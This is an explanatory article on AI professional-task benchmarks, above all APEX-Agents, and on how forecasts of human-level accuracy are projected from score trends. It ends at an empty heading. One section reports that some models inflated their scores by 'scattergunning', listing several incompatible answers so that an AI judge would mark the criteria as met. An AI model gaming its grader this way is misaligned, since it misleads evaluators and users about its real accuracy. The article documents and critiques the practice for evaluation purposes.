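# Rapid gains on professional-task benchmarks and forecasts of human-level accuracy within a year

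## What these benchmarks measure and what the one-year forecasts claim

A professional-task benchmark is a fixed set of tasks modelled on paid knowledge work, with a rule for scoring the results. The tasks come from lawyers, bankers, consultants, accountants or freelancers, and typically ask for work these people might bill for, such as a spreadsheet valuation or a contract review. AI companies and researchers have published a series of these tests since the autumn of 2025, and the best scores have risen very fast. On one test, the top score more than tripled in ten months. Several prominent people in the industry have predicted that AI will match professionals within a year or two. Whether the scores support those predictions depends on what the scores measure and on what each forecaster means by matching professionals, which varies considerably.

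### How a benchmark is made

APEX-Agents tests AI models on banking, consulting and legal work. It is a convenient example because its maker, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help build and test AI systems, published nearly all of it. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how former bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers took roles such as partner or analyst and ran a client project for five to ten days, sending emails and building spreadsheets as they would at work. Each project produced 166 files on average, and experts then wrote tasks that a model could complete only by using those files. One of the shortest tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, taking the share price from one file and the earnings from another.

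For each task, an expert also wrote a reference answer and a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria that a grader uses to check the finished work. The APEX-Agents rubrics average about four criteria, all of them required.

The grader may be a person or another AI model. APEX-Agents uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to mark each criterion as met or not met. Vidgen and colleagues compared its marks with 747 verdicts from human experts and found 98.5% agreement. Because Gemini 3 Flash also came top of the first leaderboard, they tested whether it favoured its own answers and saw no sign that it did, but this test covered only 84 criteria. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark that spans 44 occupations, uses human graders. Clark (2025), in *Eval the world economy; singularity economics; and Swiss sovereign AI*, quotes its makers' description of the procedure, in which experienced members of an occupation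 compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and rate the AI's as better, as good or worse.

The people who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them based on the results, so they could steer towards tasks those models got wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers it unclear how far this made the tasks unrepresentative of actual work. It also means that a low initial score is partly a result of selection, and some of the next generation's gain may arise because the tasks weren't tuned against the newer models.

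### What the scores count

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with four criteria each, and a model attempts every task four times. On the first attempt, it meets all four criteria on three tasks, three criteria on four tasks, two criteria on two tasks, and none on the last. Over the four attempts, it completes two tasks every time, one task twice, and two tasks once each, and it never completes the other five.

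| Measure | What it counts | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Average share of rubric criteria met, with credit for partial work | 28 of 40 criteria on the first attempt: 70% |
| Pass@1 | Share of tasks completed, with every criterion met, on a single attempt | 3 of 10 tasks: 30% |
| Pass@k, here Pass@4 | Share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts | 5 of 10 tasks: 50% |
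| Pass^k, here Pass^4 | Share of tasks solved in all k attempts | 2 of 10 tasks: 20% |

All four numbers come from the same model on the same test. Which one matters depends on how the work will be used. A memo with three of its four essential points can help a senior colleague who will finish it, but it is nearly useless to a client who will act on it as it stands.

The last two rows show how reliably the model completes tasks, which Pass@1 does not measure. If the model had an independent 30% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would solve about 76% of tasks at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.7⁴) and under 1% of them all four times (0.3⁴). The example has 50% and 20% because the model nearly always completes some tasks and never completes others. Real results are uneven in the same way. The leading model in the first APEX-Agents results had a Pass@1 of 24.0% but completed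 13.4% of the tasks on all eight attempts. If it had an independent 24% chance on every attempt, that figure would be practically zero.

Testers often run each task several times and average the outcomes, which reduces noise in Pass@1 without changing what it measures. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* specifies a single average of the repeated runs, never a best-of score.

Blind comparisons like GDPval's produce a win-or-tie rate, which is the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. Ties count in the AI's favour, so 50% is a slightly generous threshold for parity. If 10 of 100 comparisons are ties, a model at 50% has won 40 and lost 50. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on paid freelance projects, uses a similar measure called the automation rate, the share of projects where evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as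 the paid professional's. The frontier score on any benchmark is the best that any model has reached by a given date, and people usually base forecasts on the trend in that score.

Judging whether a rubric score of 60% is good requires a human baseline, which is the score that people of a stated skill get on the same tasks under stated conditions. The human level isn't necessarily 100%, because there is no reason to assume that a busy associate meets every criterion. Vidgen and colleagues asked experts who had not written the tasks to do 96 of them from scratch, to check that the tasks were feasible and the rubrics fair. These took an average of 1.37 hours each, but the paper doesn't say how many the experts passed.

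That exercise also revealed a minor fault in one task in ten, which the team fixed across the whole set. Faults that such checks miss lower the ceiling, the highest score a perfect worker could get, and grading errors can lower it too. The APEX-Agents judge wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that human experts had marked as met. If such errors were independent, about 7% of perfect four-criterion answers would fail. The true loss is probably smaller, since the judge passed all 480 of the experts' own model answers, though correct answers in unfamiliar wording may fail more often. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so near the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them.

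Changing the scaffold or the grader can also change a score, even when the tasks stay the same. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports runs of APEX-Agents tasks in a different harness, with an older version of the software environment and less reasoning effort than the public leaderboard uses, and warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Changing the grader can matter as much. Mercor uses a language model to judge answers to 213 of OpenAI's GDPval tasks, about a sixth of the full set, and reports a mean score. OpenAI reports a win-or-tie rate, so the two figures would measure different things even on identical tasks.

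The other problem is contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Mercor put the APEX-Agents prompts, rubrics and model answers online, so anyone can check the work, but a later model's training data might include the answers.

### What the forecasters said

The best-known forecast came from Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, in a February 2026 interview with the Financial Times. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026), a Fortune article, reported that he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks". Suleyman was referring to white-collar work done at a computer by lawyers, accountants, project managers or marketing people when he said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. Fortune's headline referred to all white-collar work rather than most tasks.

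In June, the host of The Verge's podcast Decoder read Suleyman's sentence about automation back to him and asked whether he still held to that timeline for people's jobs. Suleyman replied that he had said tasks, and "that does not mean jobs" (*Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*). The host was unconvinced, and reasonably so, because the original sentence had named whole professions, and a lawyer whose tasks are mostly automated has a very different job. Suleyman said that benchmark scores had risen steadily with each tenfold increase in computing power for over a decade, and that he was extrapolating from that trend. By his own dates, the automation he forecast should happen between February and August 2027.

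Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made a tighter forecast in the autumn of 2025, also by extending trends. According to a summary in the trade publication PPC Land, models might work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and at least one could match human experts across many industries by the end of that year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar timeline for a more demanding standard. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote in January 2026 that "powerful AI" might be only one to two years away, or considerably further. He defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields that can carry out tasks of days or weeks without supervision. His argument is conditional: "If the exponential continues—which is not certain", then AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Axios'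 *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted his separate forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. In August 2026, Elon Musk said that AI would surpass people at anything purely digital by the end of 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026).

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, answered Suleyman within days. The claim about most tasks in 18 months "is not a prediction. It is marketing", he wrote, in a post that Business Today's *'White-collar jobs aren't going away...'* (2026) reported at length. But his examples mostly concern the effects of automating tasks, and they could hold even if Suleyman turned out to be right about the tasks themselves. Radiologists spend about a third of their time reading scans, and demand for them has boomed since people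 forecast their disappearance. London is short of homes because of planning rules and neighbours who object, and software that drafts a perfect planning review will not make the neighbours withdraw their objections. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, which Garicano wrote later, grants the technical forecast for the sake of argument but denies that automating tasks would eliminate the jobs. On that narrower question, his view is close to the one Suleyman expressed in June.

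### Three predictions in one sentence

Much of this disagreement comes from stating three predictions as one. They need separate names because evidence for one can be almost useless as evidence for another.

The *score prediction* is that the frontier score on a given benchmark will reach a specific number by a specific date. Supporting it requires earlier scores on the same tasks under the same scoring rule, with scaffolds similar enough to compare, and some reason to expect the trend to hold. It doesn't require knowledge of the profession being tested, such as law. Anyone can check the result when the date arrives.

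The *parity prediction* is that AI will match measured people on the same tasks. Testing it takes more than a high AI score, because someone must also measure people, through a human baseline or a blind comparison, and state who they were and how much time they had. Schrittwieser's forecast about experts and Suleyman's about human-level performance are both parity predictions. When Decoder's host pressed Suleyman on how he measures human level in conversation, he cited his assistant's daily briefing, which he finds better than what his chief of staff can produce, and the millions of people who use chatbots for advice. Neither is a measurement of AI and people on the same tasks.

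The *job prediction* is that AI will do the work an employer now pays a person to do. "Fully automated" suggests this prediction, but leaves open whether AI will have replaced the workers or only be able to. The Financial Times column reprinted as The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) also notes this ambiguity. Testing the prediction requires evidence from workplaces about whether the output meets an employer's own standard, what happens to the parts of the job that no test contains, and eventually who gets hired. Those untested parts are a large share of the job. Before writing any tasks, the APEX-Agents team surveyed 227 finance professionals, consultants and lawyers, who reported spending only 47% of their working time on core activities. The rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time.

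In Garicano's account, how much this matters depends on how easily an employer can separate a task from the rest of the job. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, and US employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. Accountants looked just as exposed, with a 2013 study giving them a 94% chance of automation. But accountants also interpret tax law for particular clients, sign audits and bear legal liability. Official US projections have their occupation growing by 5% through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping clerks falls by 6%. These projections can hardly settle what much stronger AI will do, but they show that two occupations with heavily overlapping tasks can have different prospects.

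Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had, and that he was "delighted to be wrong", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). The economist Daron Acemoglu expects the gap between what AI can do and how much it is used to persist. Centrum.cz's *Šéf AI v Microsoftu sliboval revoluci za 18 měsíců* reports his estimate that AI could technically affect about 20% of the work in the American economy and that firms will exploit about a quarter of that within ten years, or 5% of the total. Suleyman himself shared the estimate in October 2026. Acemoglu calls it "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, and it rests on a view of how AI will develop through the late 2020s that the forecasters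 above would reject.

It is easy to confuse a prediction about benchmark scores with a prediction about jobs. A January 2026 TechCrunch article on APEX-Agents, republished by BusinessGhana, suggested that a model that could reliably answer the test's legal questions could effectively replace many of today's lawyers. The article cited no measurements of lawyers to support this inference. A few weeks later, Epoch AI addressed the same inference in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), calling benchmarks a "fundamentally flawed" way to anticipate when AI can do people's jobs.

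That verdict applies more to high scores than to low ones. Yiyou Sun, a core author of a University of California, Berkeley benchmark, said in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* that his team built it to test the claim that agents will surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. Models that fail most of a fair sample of a profession's tasks are not ready to do that profession's work unaided, but passing nearly all of them would still leave untested the 53% of the working week that Mercor's professionals spent on other things.

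## How a score trend is projected forward

To predict a score, a forecaster collects the frontier scores so far, assumes that they will keep growing in some regular way, and calculates the value at a later date. Early scores fit several patterns of growth about equally well, but the scores those patterns predict for a year later can differ by tens of points.

### Straight lines and S-curves

Suppose the best score on an invented benchmark rises from 20% to 30% in three months. The simplest projection is a straight line in percent, which assumes another ten points every three months. If p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, the forecast for h further intervals of the same length is:

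p₂ + h(p₂ − p₁)

If a score starts at 30% and keeps rising 10 percentage points every three months, it would reach 30 + 4 × 10 = 70% after a year. The formula has no cap at 100%, so it gives 110% after two years.

A straight line in log-odds avoids this. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a score of 20% means odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, ln(p/(1 − p)), and they have no upper limit. They can rise for ever while the percentage only creeps towards 100. The forecaster converts both scores into log-odds, L₁ and L₂, extends the line, and converts the result back into a percentage:

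L = L₂ + h(L₂ − L₁), then p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

Here L₁ is −1.386 and L₂ is −0.847, a gain of 0.539 per quarter. At that rate, the log-odds reach 1.309 after four more quarters, which corresponds to a score of about 79%. The odds multiply by about 1.7 each quarter.

| Time after the second score | Straight line | Log-odds line | Log-odds line with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 56% | 54% |
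| 12 months | 70% | 79% | 74% |
| 18 months | 90% | 92% | 84% |
| 24 months | 110% | 97% | 88% |

A straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in percent. It is steepest at 50%, where the example gains about 54 points a year, and much flatter at 90%, where it gains 19. For a benchmark that starts at 20% or 30%, an S-curve gives higher forecasts than a straight line in percent for the first 18 months, though people sometimes choose it as the more cautious option because it eventually flattens out.

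The last column assumes a ceiling of 90%. The straight line reaches 90% only after 18 months, when the forecaster cuts it off, so its one-year forecast is still 70%. The log-odds line has to level off gradually towards 90%, so the forecaster replaces ln(p/(1 − p)) with ln(p/(0.9 − p)), which lowers the one-year forecast from 79% to 74%.

Epoch AI makes a similar correction with real data. Its *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the original version of the main tiers of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. The highest achievable score was therefore 57%, so Epoch would treat a raw score of 45% as 79%. Epoch could make this correction because someone had checked the problems. A forecaster can't work out the ceiling from early scores alone, since S-curves with different ceilings look alike until growth slows.

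### How small errors become large ones

If the tasks are a sample from a larger body of work, the scores of 20% and 30% are estimates, not the exact values assumed so far. Each has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points for the score of 20% and 4.6 for the score of 30%.

These errors look harmless, but the projection multiplies them. If they are independent, the standard error of the ten-point gain is √(4.0² + 4.6²), or 6.1 points. Over a year, that becomes a slope of 40 points with a standard error of 24. The forecast itself is p₂ + 4(p₂ − p₁), which is 5p₂ − 4p₁, so its standard error is:

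√(25 × 0.21/n + 16 × 0.16/n) = √(7.81/n)

For 100 tasks, the standard error of the forecast is 28 points. The 95% range around the forecast of 70% therefore runs from 15% to 125%, which is too wide to be useful. The log-odds line stays within possible scores, but its range of 17% to 99% is just as unhelpful. The nine-point gap between the two methods is minor compared with either range.

Adding tasks reduces the standard error of the straight-line forecast slowly, and getting it down to 5 points would take more than 3,000 tasks. Waiting longer between the two scores reduces the error with fewer tasks. If the same two scores on 100 tasks had come a year apart, the forecast for the following year would be 40%, with a standard error of 10 points, because the forecaster would be extending the line by one interval rather than four.

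Using the same tasks on both dates also reduces the error, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and much of that effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the newer model solves 13 that the older one failed and fails 3 that the older one solved. The gain is still ten points, but its standard error is now √((0.13 + 0.03 − 0.10²)/100), or 3.9 points instead of 6.1. The standard error of the one-year forecast falls from 28 points to 18.

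If the prediction concerns only the score on those exact 100 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no error. The score still varies by chance from run to run, and averaging repeated runs reduces that error. The larger error, from the choice of tasks, matters when someone treats the score as evidence about legal or financial work in general.

The choice of models can also bias the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to keep only the models that beat every earlier score on release. Epoch and the evaluation group METR have both followed it. This selects for luck as well as ability. If companies released ten models in a year, all with a true success rate of 50%, and tested each on 100 tasks with independent errors, the first model would score about 50% on average, but the best of the ten would score about 58%. A line through the record-setters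 would show progress of roughly eight points a year when there was none. With only two releases, the expected best score would be about 53%, so more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

The bias can also go the other way, since one lucky record early in the series makes later growth look slower. A forecaster can avoid most of this bias by choosing models without looking at their scores, for example by taking every main numbered release from the large companies. Epoch repeated its analysis on such a list and in two other ways, and its broad conclusions held. This is reassuring for measures that combine many tests, but a single benchmark of 100 tasks is much less protected from the bias.

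### One ability scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark also gives a forecaster very little history. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so the trend often ends soon after it becomes clear. The third method gets round this by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

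score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, whereas the score climbs slowly if they range from trivial to nearly impossible.

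A computer estimates C, D and α by searching for the values that bring the formula's scores closest to the real ones. This works because some models have scores on both old and new benchmarks, which show how much harder the new ones are. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they would link the benchmarks too weakly.

The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its numbers are partly a convention, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which gives a range of plausible values for every other model and covers 59 benchmarks, including APEX-Agents, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

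Forecasters extend the frontier's ability in a straight line and use the formula to convert the result back into a score. The formula can also be written as ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D), so a steady rise in ability produces a steady rise in log-odds on every benchmark. This method therefore also projects log-odds in a straight line, but its growth rate comes from dozens of tests instead of one.

The projection then depends heavily on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch puts the slope of WeirdML, a coding test, at 0.08 and that of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, at 0.21. At that rate of growth, a top score of 30% would rise in a year to 57% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and to 89% on one with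 ARC-AGI's.

People most want forecasts for new benchmarks, but those are the ones whose slope and difficulty are least certain. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because nearly all the scores so far lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Scores near the top also give imprecise estimates. In a toy model from the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier fixes an AI's ability to within 0.75 index points, but a score of 95% fixes it only to within 4. The curve is about five times flatter at 95%, so the same error in the score produces an error in ability about five times as large.

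The method also assumes that one number can describe a model, which is a simplification, though a less drastic one than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones. Some of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, since a much newer model tends to score higher on almost everything. However, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that requires interpreting images. They suggest that when a benchmark fits the common scale badly, projecting from its own scores may work better.

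### Capability has no natural unit

The frontier on Epoch's index has followed a nearly straight line since late 2024. This would mean that AI has improved by the same amount each year only if every index point represented the same amount of capability, and it isn't clear that any scale works that way.

Suppose three successive models score 50%, 80% and 94% on the same test. In percentage points, progress has slowed, from a gain of 30 to a gain of 14. In log-odds, it is steady, because the odds of passing a task went from 1 to 4 to about 16. Measured by failure rate, it has accelerated, because the rate fell by a factor of 2.5 and then by a factor of more than 3. All three descriptions are correct. We would need to know how much capability separates 50% from 80% to tell which one describes the growth of capability, and the scores show only the order of the models and how many tasks each passed.

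Fitting a scale across many benchmarks doesn't fully solve this, because the spacing between models depends on the curve the formula assumes. With the logistic curve, going from 80% to 95% on a benchmark takes two and a half times as large an increase in ability as going from 50% to 65%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which predicted scores just as well, but with that line the two gains take the same increase in ability.

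The overall trend would probably look similar with either curve, because frontier models usually score in the middle range of at least a few benchmarks, where the two curves nearly agree. The choice of benchmarks is a more serious concern. Ho and colleagues say that theirs probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. If developers improve models fastest in those areas, the index will rise faster than it would with a different mix of tests, and no statistical fit can show which mix is right.

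The same AI progress can look linear or exponential depending on the measure. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. When Epoch AI launched its index, it found that a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year on the index means the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year.

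Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about need not be linear in its index. It still holds that a ten-point jump should, in theory, be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, and that a steeper slope indicates faster progress. On that basis, its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that growth nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The index does show this change, but calling it a doubling in the growth of capability assumes that equal point gains represent equal gains in capability. Even on an agreed scale, such changes are hard to detect reliably. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

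For many purposes, the choice of scale doesn't matter as long as the index predicts scores. The units cancel when the formula turns ability back into a percentage, much as a weather forecast works equally well in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the projection also assumes that the trend will stay straight, and that assumption depends on the scale. One could stretch the upper part of the scale and reshape the S-curves to match, and every existing score would fit exactly as before. The past trend would then bend upwards, and a straight line drawn from its latest section would lead to a different forecast. The case for using the index to forecast therefore depends on whether straight lines on this particular scale have continued, which people can check.

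### How well the index predicts unseen scores

Ho and colleagues tested their formula by hiding a tenth of the scores at a time, fitting it to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. It explained 86% of the variation, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The straight line with cut-offs explained 87%. This is good evidence that a model's results on some benchmarks can be used to predict its results on others. But it doesn't test forecasting, because the formula needs other scores from the same model, and a forecaster has none for models that don't exist yet.

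Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the frontier as it stood at the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The projection was slightly too low. Every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model, and they had deliberately chosen a date just before these models appeared because they considered it close to the worst case for such a projection.

Epoch's 2026 study of acceleration fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series, measured how far each curve's predictions were from the results of later releases, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main comparison covered predictions up to six months ahead. On the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score, a pair of straight lines was most accurate, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several curves that bend upwards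 did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line was most accurate and there was no sign of acceleration, although the data included only about a year of models from before the change.

Fitting the pair of lines requires knowing that reasoning models are a separate group, which no forecaster knew in the summer of 2024. A single line fitted to Epoch's published index values for the five record-setters from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 reaches only 131 by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out at 150. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, the expected score is about 5% for a model at 131 and 72% for one at 150. The early values are uncertain, but even with GPT-4 at the bottom of its plausible range, the line reaches only 137.

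The same exercise a year later works almost perfectly. A line through the six record-setters from o1-mini, in September 2024, to GPT-5 reaches 162.0 by 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Epoch puts that model at 162.5. Neither case is a true forecast, because Epoch calculated all these values with later scores included, and the successful line starts where the trend changed. Still, the same method missed by 19 points when a new way of building models arrived during the forecast period and by half a point when nothing comparable did, and it was not possible to tell from the scores available beforehand which would happen.

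It is also uncertain how far the index's record applies to professional work. Epoch points out that the three measures with clear acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check, such as contract review.

Using the index to predict when AI will match people adds another source of error, because people also need a position on its scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, treats nine levels of human skill, from an average person to committees of experts, as extra models taking the tests. On its measure of fluid intelligence, AI has probably passed the average person, and would pass the top human levels in 2027 and 2028 if the trend continued in a straight line. Four of the ten fitting runs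 settled on a different solution, which placed the human levels slightly differently and moved those dates by a few months to years.

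## APEX-Agents: from 24% to 84% in ten months

In January 2026, the best AI model completed 24% of the tasks on APEX-Agents on a single attempt. By mid-November, the top score was 84%. Mercor changed the test between the two results, so the two scores can't be used to measure how much of the rise came from better models. APEX-Agents is still a good first case for the methods above, because by early February the leaderboard had two record scores to draw a line through and Mercor's chief executive had predicted the top score for the end of the year.

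### The first scores and a forecast

The original benchmark has 480 tasks, divided equally between investment banking, consulting and corporate law and set in 33 simulated projects. The experts who wrote the tasks estimated that each would take a professional 1.8 hours on average. The finished product is usually short. According to Vidgen and colleagues, 422 of the tasks ask only for a typed reply, and the other 58 ask for a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The hard part is finding the right inputs among the project's files and getting every step of the analysis right. On the 92 tasks with a single grading criterion, an answer with one wrong number earns no credit.

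Mercor ran eight models through every task eight times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first with a Pass@1 of 24.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 23.0%, a difference small enough to be chance, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 18.4%. GPT-5.2 solved the largest share of tasks at least once in eight tries, 40.0%. On 21 January, the day Mercor launched the leaderboard, Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026) wrote in *Introducing APEX-Agents* that "no model is ready to replace a professional end-to-end". Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, compared the models to an intern who gets the answer right a quarter of the time. A year earlier the intern had been right 5% or 10% of the time, he said, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI, falliscono nel 75% dei compiti professionali reali*.

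Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks later, on 5 February. It scored 29.8%, and about 45% with a few more tries, according to AI News' *Maybe AI agents can be lawyers after all* (2026). Foody said that "jumping from 18.4% to 29.8% in a few months is insane". He was comparing two Claude models, and the top score on the benchmark rose about half as much, from 24.0% to 29.8%.

Foody also told Business Insider that he expected success rates closer to 50% by the end of the year. The article's headline, preserved in Briefly's *AI agents failed at real-world consulting tasks*, turned this prediction about scores into one about jobs by adding that AI was on track to replace consultants.

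### Four projections from two scores

A forecaster checking Foody's number in February had to choose a date for the first score. Mercor published the score on 21 January, 15 days before Opus 4.6 came out, but Google had released the model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 17 December, 50 days before Opus 4.6. The 5.8-point gain is therefore about 11.6 points a month by leaderboard dates and 3.5 by release dates. Extending each rate to 31 December 2026 with each of the two straight-line methods gives four forecasts.

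| Dates used | Method | Forecast for 31 December | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard dates, 15 days apart | Straight line in percent | 157% | 49% to 265% |
| Leaderboard dates, 15 days apart | Straight line in log-odds | 99.6% | 52% to 100% |
| Release dates, 50 days apart | Straight line in percent | 68% | 34% to 102% |
| Release dates, 50 days apart | Straight line in log-odds | 75% | 34% to 94% |

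The ranges cover only sampling error. Vidgen and colleagues give a 95% range of 20.7% to 27.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, which means a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the table uses an assumed 1.8 points for Opus 4.6. If the two errors are independent, the gain of 5.8 points has a standard error of 2.5 points. Extending the straight line to the end of December multiplies that gain by 6.6 using release dates and by 22 using leaderboard dates.

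Treating the two scores as independent overstates the uncertainty, because both models attempted the same tasks. In January, Mercor tested a similar gap, the 5.6 points between Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5, and got a p-value of 0.0005. That suggests a standard error of roughly 1.6 points for a gap of this size. With that standard error, the straight line through release dates gives a range of about 45% to 91%, which is narrower but still includes both Foody's forecast and near-saturation.

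Release dates are the more sensible choice. The 15-day interval reflects when Mercor finished its benchmark, not how fast models were improving. If Mercor had launched the leaderboard one day before Opus 4.6 was released, the same calculation would have projected that AI would complete every task within two weeks.

Even with release dates, the forecast depends on which models one picks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 73 days before its successor, and a line through the two Claude models that impressed Foody reaches 81% by the end of the year in percent, or 88% in log-odds. His remark about the intern implies slower growth, from somewhere between 5% and 10% to 24% in a year. Another year at that rate gives 38% to 43% in percent and 47% to 65% in log-odds. His forecast of nearly 50% fits this slower growth much better than it fits the jump he called insane. The earlier figures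 were loose, spoken ones, but they covered a full year, so they may be more useful here than 50 days of precise data.

### Marks for giving several answers

The record kept rising in the spring. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 34.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.5%, according to Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX*. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then took first place with 49.6%, which Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* announced before Claude Fable 5 came out in June. Foody's forecast seemed to have come true with more than half the year left.

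In early July, Mercor's researchers discovered that some models were gaining marks by hedging. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning", which they define as giving several answers when the project's files specify a single one. It worked because the judge marked a rubric criterion as met if the response contained the correct information, even alongside incompatible answers. Suppose a banking task could use either the mean or the median of a set of company valuations, and the rubric expects one of them. A model that guesses between them passes half the time, while a model that reports both always passes, even though a banker would be expected to choose one for the client.

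Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this. Bennett and colleagues don't name the models, but one was almost certainly Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Claude Opus 5 came out later in the summer, Mercor announced it as the new leader in *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*, though its score of 43.5% was six points below Gemini 3.5 Flash's earlier record.

Some of the hedging was reasonable. Bennett and colleagues admit that the original tasks could have been more specific, and where the files don't settle a question, giving both answers is an honest way to show that. The same vagueness hurt models that didn't hedge. A model could choose a defensible method, carry it out perfectly and still fail because the task's author had another method in mind. Version 1.0 therefore gave too much credit for hedging and set too low a limit on what models could score without it.

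Mercor tried to fix both problems in version 1.1, released on 8 September. Its experts chose 80 tasks in each field, 240 in all, and audited them three times to make sure that each had one correct answer and that a model could find the information needed to reach it. Where a task had been ambiguous, they usually put the missing detail in the project's emails or documents, just as a real office might have a message saying which convention the firm uses. The new instructions state that such details may be in the files, define scattergunning, and warn that a hedged answer will score zero.

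Mercor also replaced the judge with a DeepSeek model, using a prompt that the team tuned on 1,407 hand-labelled verdicts. Under the prompt's rules, the judge fails any criterion on which the answer hedges. It detects hedging far better than a judge without those rules and was more accurate than the average human grader on a panel of three. But it also wrongly fails 8.0% of the criteria that it should pass, compared with 5.3% for the judge without the rules. If those errors were independent across a task's four or so criteria, a perfect worker would pass only about 72% of the tasks. Models have since scored well above that, so the errors must cluster on certain kinds of answer, but nobody knows exactly what the highest achievable score is.

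The test conditions also changed. In January, models had up to 250 steps per task and eight attempts at each, mostly with high reasoning effort. Mercor now runs three attempts at maximum effort in a different scaffold. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* sets a limit of 100 turns and warns that results obtained with a different step limit may not be comparable with the leaderboard.

### Why the scores don't form one line

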